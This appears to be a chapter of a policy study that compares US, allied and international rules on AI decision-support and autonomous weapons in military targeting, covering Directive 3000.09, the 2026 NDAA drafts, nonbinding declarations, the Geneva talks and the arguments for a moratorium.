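Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and last revised in 2023, is the main American rule on autonomy in weapons. Designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive does not define "appropriate", and American diplomats have told the UN weapons talks that no single level suits every weapon. The Congressional Research Service reads the phrase as requiring people to decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not to control it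 by hand. A commander who sends a drone to attack any enemy radar it finds in an empty desert over the next two hours may therefore have exercised enough judgment before the launch, even if nobody checks each radar.

The more demanding requirements are procedural. Testers must show that the weapon works in realistic conditions. Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. Some categories are exempt from this senior review, such as human-supervised systems that defend a ship or base against a missile barrage. The deputy secretary can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

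The directive largely excludes decision support because it covers only weapon systems. It applies to a Patriot battery but not to a program that ranks 1,000 houses for a targeting board. It classifies weapons by who selects the target. If an operator does, the weapon is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review, even if its own sensors found and ranked the candidates. This gives developers a reason to add an "approve" button to an autonomous weapon, because the button could spare them the review even if the person pressing it has no time to judge the target.

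The Pentagon's general AI policy covers decision support. In 2020 the department adopted five ethical principles, one of which calls for traceable systems, and it now implements them under the name "Responsible AI". By February 2026 it had reported 378 uses of AI, and a strategy it issued that January gives priority to speed. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the Pentagon's chief AI office, which oversees the policy, had trouble with collaboration and staffing. The report recommended that the office define roles, responsibilities and a meeting frequency for the forum meant to resolve Responsible AI issues. Without these, the forum is unlikely to restrain a targeting programme that commanders want to expand.

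### What the Senate bills would add

In May and June 2026, senators introduced several bills on military AI. The Senate Armed Services Committee then wrote much of their content into its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defence policy. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the committee's Republican majority accepted text that largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of military AI.

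Its central phrase, "ultimate human responsibility", also appears in the title of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes the aim as keeping human authority over lethal force. Under the committee's definition, a commander or operator must be able to supervise the system, intervene in or stop its use of force, ensure that it complies with the law, and understand the context in which it operates.

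The framework covers AI used in targeting as well as autonomous weapons, but this definition suits weapons better. A decision-support system never uses force itself, so a person can always prevent a strike by withholding approval. Lavender would pass that part of the test even if its users spent 20 seconds on each name. The duties to follow the law and understand the context are more useful, as is a requirement to train staff to question and override the software. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate bill would require staff to send uncertain or anomalous outputs for further human review, a rule that fits decision support well. Even that rule could fail in a chain of systems. In the fruit-packing shed case, the fusion program hid the doubtful scores before any reviewer saw them.

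Senator Adam Schiff's bill, as Just Security describes it, would make one named commander legally answerable for each attack or type of attack. The committee text is less specific and would direct the defence secretary to issue regulations that keep force under a clear and accountable human chain of command. Naming a commander in advance makes it harder for officials to blame one another afterwards, but the military could define a type of attack broadly enough to include a whole air campaign. Naming a commander also doesn't create criminal liability where everyone acted in good faith.

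The most valuable clause for investigators would require systems to record the data and logic behind target selection. In the shed case, those records would probably have included both original scores and the rule that combined them. They might not have included the other 39 targets on the list, any refusals by analysts, or the major's reasons, because those are human actions outside the software. Kelly's own bill would also require the Pentagon to retain records of targeting decisions, which could fill part of that gap.

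The committee also wants a repository of incidents involving system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Including near misses is an improvement because they reveal faults before anyone dies. But people can report an AI incident only if they recognise it as one. After the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, the military said it had no way of knowing whether AI was involved. At Minab, if working software merely passed on an old database entry, staff could reasonably conclude that no system had failed. Just Security notes that few of the senators' bills specifically require reports of civilian harm or of people relying too much on the software.

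The testing rules go further than the current directive. Reviewers would have to consider risks to people and objects that are not targets, and the Pentagon's operational testing office would have to check that systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Schiff's bill is more specific and requires tests with a realistic civilian presence. The weak point is funding, since the Pentagon's budget request would cut the testing office by two-thirds.

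Like a bill by Senator Elissa Slotkin, the committee text prohibits certain domestic surveillance, the use of AI to decide on a nuclear launch, and lethal force by autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment. Slotkin's bill would have let the defence secretary waive the last prohibition in extraordinary circumstances if the weapon made no more errors than trained humans doing similar work. The committee dropped the waiver. That makes the ban stricter, but it also removes the comparison with humans, which was one of the few measurable standards in any of the bills. The comparison would have been hard to apply because good statistics on human targeting errors are lacking, though it might have pushed the Pentagon to collect some.

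### The House clause on decision support

The House bill would instead order the Pentagon to revise Directive 3000.09 to cover AI systems meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about the use of force. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the wording extends to operational planning, target development, weaponeering and recommendations to engage. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change". He argued that conventional planning has built-in checks because it involves many people with different expertise, whereas it is almost impossible to see how an AI system weighed the same factors.

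This clause reaches earlier in the targeting cycle than anything in the Senate text. In the shed case, it would cover the image model, the fusion program, the language model that wrote the summary, and the ranking tool. Its weakness is that Congress would leave the policy's content to the Pentagon. The revised policy would have to address human responsibility, audit and traceability, testing, training and human intervention, and sort systems into categories with different limits. But the clause sets no error rate, no minimum review time and no list of records to keep.

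Two phrases would also cause arguments. An official could claim that a program that chooses which drone footage analysts watch does not "materially" influence a decision to strike, though it has a large effect on which buildings become targets. The clause also applies only to AI-enabled systems, so even this broad rule would probably not cover the old database entry behind the Minab strike. It could cover the software that displayed the entry, and a well-written policy would require that software to show when somebody last confirmed an entry.

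A companion clause would set up a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The two chambers' texts complement each other fairly well, because the Senate's sets more definite duties and the House's covers more of the software.

### Whether any of this is law

As of 8 December 2026, the US defense authorization bill for fiscal year 2027 had not become law. The House had passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing that version with the Senate committee's draft in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. A new text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), appeared on 8 December. It provides for a joint explanatory statement,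 which normally accompanies a compromise between the two chambers. Both chambers still had to pass the new text, and the president had to sign it.

Negotiators often soften or drop clauses at this stage, so the December text may not keep the targeting rules in the summer drafts. Even if it keeps them all, their effect will depend largely on regulations and policies that the Pentagon has yet to write.

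### Declarations that bind nobody

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and issued a revised text that November. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but Russia and China have not. It covers decision support as well as weapons, and on paper it applies earlier in the process than the Pentagon's own directive. Endorsing states agree to reduce unintended bias, to let their own defence staff audit data sources and documentation, and to test systems throughout their lives. They also agree to train the people who use or approve AI systems to understand the systems' limits and resist automation bias.

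These duties are sensible, and several would have applied to the officer's decision to lower a threshold from 80 to 60. But the declaration is explicitly not legally binding, so a family whose house was on the longer list produced by the lower threshold could not rely on it in court. Each state judges its own compliance, and the only auditors the declaration mentions work for the armed forces they would audit.

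The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM. At the first, in The Hague in 2023, about 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action. About as many, but not China, endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in 2024. It stated that humans remain responsible for military AI and can never transfer that responsibility to machines. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a set of 20 principles, and the United States and China declined. The principles included clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing and training.

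Support may have fallen partly because the wording became more specific, but the American government also changed between the second and third summits, and relations between Washington and its allies worsened. Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine did sign, so the principles at least matter as a statement of what some active military powers consider acceptable.

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI as a whole in December 2024, by 159 votes to two, with Russia and North Korea opposed and five states abstaining. The resolution, which is a recommendation, affirms that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle. This supports the view that a state's legal duties begin well before the final approval, but the resolution does not specify what the law requires of someone who labels data or sets a threshold. A 2025 resolution arranged informal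 discussions in Geneva for 2026.

### The Geneva decision on autonomous weapons

The talks closest to a treaty negotiation cover only autonomous weapons. States have held them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to start developing international rules. The Science Diplomat reported that month, in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, that experts have two years to draft a text and that governments did not decide whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Decisions under the convention require consensus, so either country could block a treaty.

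Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not cover most decision-support systems. The experts' earlier drafts described an autonomous weapon as one that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention in those tasks. A system falls outside that description if a person authorizes each strike.

The new talks could still affect decision support indirectly, depending on what counts as human intervention. If the eventual text required the person who intervenes to have enough time and information to assess the target, an army's "decision-support system" might meet the definition of an autonomous weapon when officers approved a name every 20 seconds. If any approval counted as intervention, the treaty would have the same loophole as the American directive, and states could comply by employing more people to approve targets. The negotiators may avoid the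 question, since a strict standard would cover systems already in use.

### Britain and Australia

National policies can be stricter than international declarations because a ministry can order its own staff to follow them. Britain's Joint Service Publication 936, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, covers AI in general, including decision support. Its rules apply to a system's planning, data, testing, integration and use. Each main defence organisation must have a senior officer for responsible AI, and projects with greater ethical risks need approval at a higher level.

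This policy comes closer than the American directive to regulating data and configuration, but it is still internal. A commander who ignores it can face discipline, but it does not itself give civilians abroad a right to compensation, and outsiders seldom see the assessments. It also regulates the system more closely than the individual strike, so it is less useful for establishing why a particular building became a target.

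Under Australia's defence policy, a named accountable officer must answer for the use of AI. This could help a colonel who inherits another commander's settings, if the policy makes clear which of them is the accountable officer and when the duty passes from one to the other. An officer without the power to refuse a system or change its configuration would be in a moral crumple zone, blamed for failures they had little control over.

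### The instruments compared

The table shows what each instrument contributes at five stages. It lists rules about testing under configuration because tests apply to a system with particular settings.

| Instrument | Data | Configuration | Authorization | Records | Review after a strike | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I (1977) | Covered indirectly, by the duty to verify targets | The same | Distinction, proportionality and precautions | None specified | Commanders must report and repress breaches | Yes, on its parties; core rules bind other states too |
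| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Auditable sources, for weapons only | Testing and senior review, for weapons only | Appropriate human judgment, for weapons only | Auditable technology, for weapons only | None for individual strikes | Inside the Pentagon, with waivers |
| Senate committee text (June 2026) | No rule on selection | Realistic tests and review before fielding | Ultimate human responsibility | Data and logic of target selection | Repository of failures and near misses | Only if enacted |
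| House text (July 2026) | Traceability, in a policy the Pentagon would write | Testing and categories of system, in the same policy | Human responsibility and intervention, in the same policy | Auditability, in the same policy | AI incident reports | Only if enacted |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Less bias, auditable sources | Tests throughout a system's life | Trained users and approvers | Auditable documentation | Response to system failures | No |
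| REAIM principles (2026) | No detailed rule | Risk assessment and testing | Clear chain of command | No detailed rule | No detailed rule | No |
| General Assembly resolution (2024) | International law applies | International law applies | International law applies | None specified | None specified | No |
| Geneva talks (from 2026) | Autonomous weapons only | Autonomous weapons only | Autonomous weapons only | Not yet drafted | Not yet drafted | Undecided |
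| Britain's JSP 936 (2024) | Rules on data | Testing and risk approval | Human responsibility | Documentation of the system | No specific inquiry into strikes | Inside the ministry |

Additional Protocol I is the only instrument in the table that already imposes binding international duties, and neither the United States nor Israel has joined it. Its rules bind American and Israeli strikes only where they are also customary law, the unwritten rules that bind every state. The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions largely are. The protocol also predates confidence thresholds and does not mention them. Lawyers can derive a good deal from its duty to verify targets, as Wolf does, but a state that disagrees can follow its own narrower reading. In the records column, only the Senate clause would specifically require a system to keep a record of why it selected a target, and in early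 December it was still a proposal.

### A moratorium or no new rules

Human Rights Watch proposes a moratorium before states write more safeguards. It argues that an army's choice to act in haste does not legally excuse weak verification. Armies also do not publish current error rates for their targeting software, which strengthens the case for a pause. Outsiders now have to prove harm from evidence they cannot see, whereas under a moratorium an army would have to show that a system was safe enough before using it.

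Pausing the use of targeting software could reduce mistaken strikes even if people have a higher error rate than the software. Suppose an army using software attacks 1,000 targets in a week and 5% are wrong, while the same army without it attacks 200 and 10% are wrong. The software halves the error rate, but the army hits 50 wrong targets with it and 20 without. A faster campaign might sometimes save enough lives by ending the war sooner to outweigh the extra mistaken strikes, as defenders of the software would argue, but nobody has good evidence that it generally does.

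A general moratorium would still have serious problems. It would need a definition that separates targeting software from maps, databases and translation tools, and it could also ban programs that search for schools and hospitals near a target. Other states could check compliance only by inspecting classified networks, which no major military would allow, so an army that respected the ban could face an enemy that secretly ignored it.

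Opponents of new restrictions add that the law of war already covers every strike, whatever tools the planners used. The United States and Russia have both made versions of this argument in the UN talks. The argument is legally correct, but it does not help an investigator whose evidence has disappeared. Bill Bender, a retired general and former chief information officer of the US Air Force, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI in target planning "begs for legislative oversight", but warned that needless controls could make the military miss opportunities. He expects the hard part to be loosening restrictions quickly enough as the software improves.

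Bender's concern is a good reason to tie restrictions to test results, so that a better system can be used more widely without a new law, but it does not justify having no restrictions. Congress passes a defence authorization act every year, so it has regular chances to correct outdated rules. *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, supports robust rules in this year's act.

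A narrower moratorium would avoid some of these problems. A state could bar software from proposing people as targets based on their contacts and movements until independent testers had measured how many of the proposed names were wrong in the area where it would be used. The state could keep using programs that warn of nearby civilians or track a missile launcher already in view. Foreign governments still couldn't verify compliance, so the rule would have to start in domestic law, with an inspector cleared to examine the system and authorized to switch off the barred function.
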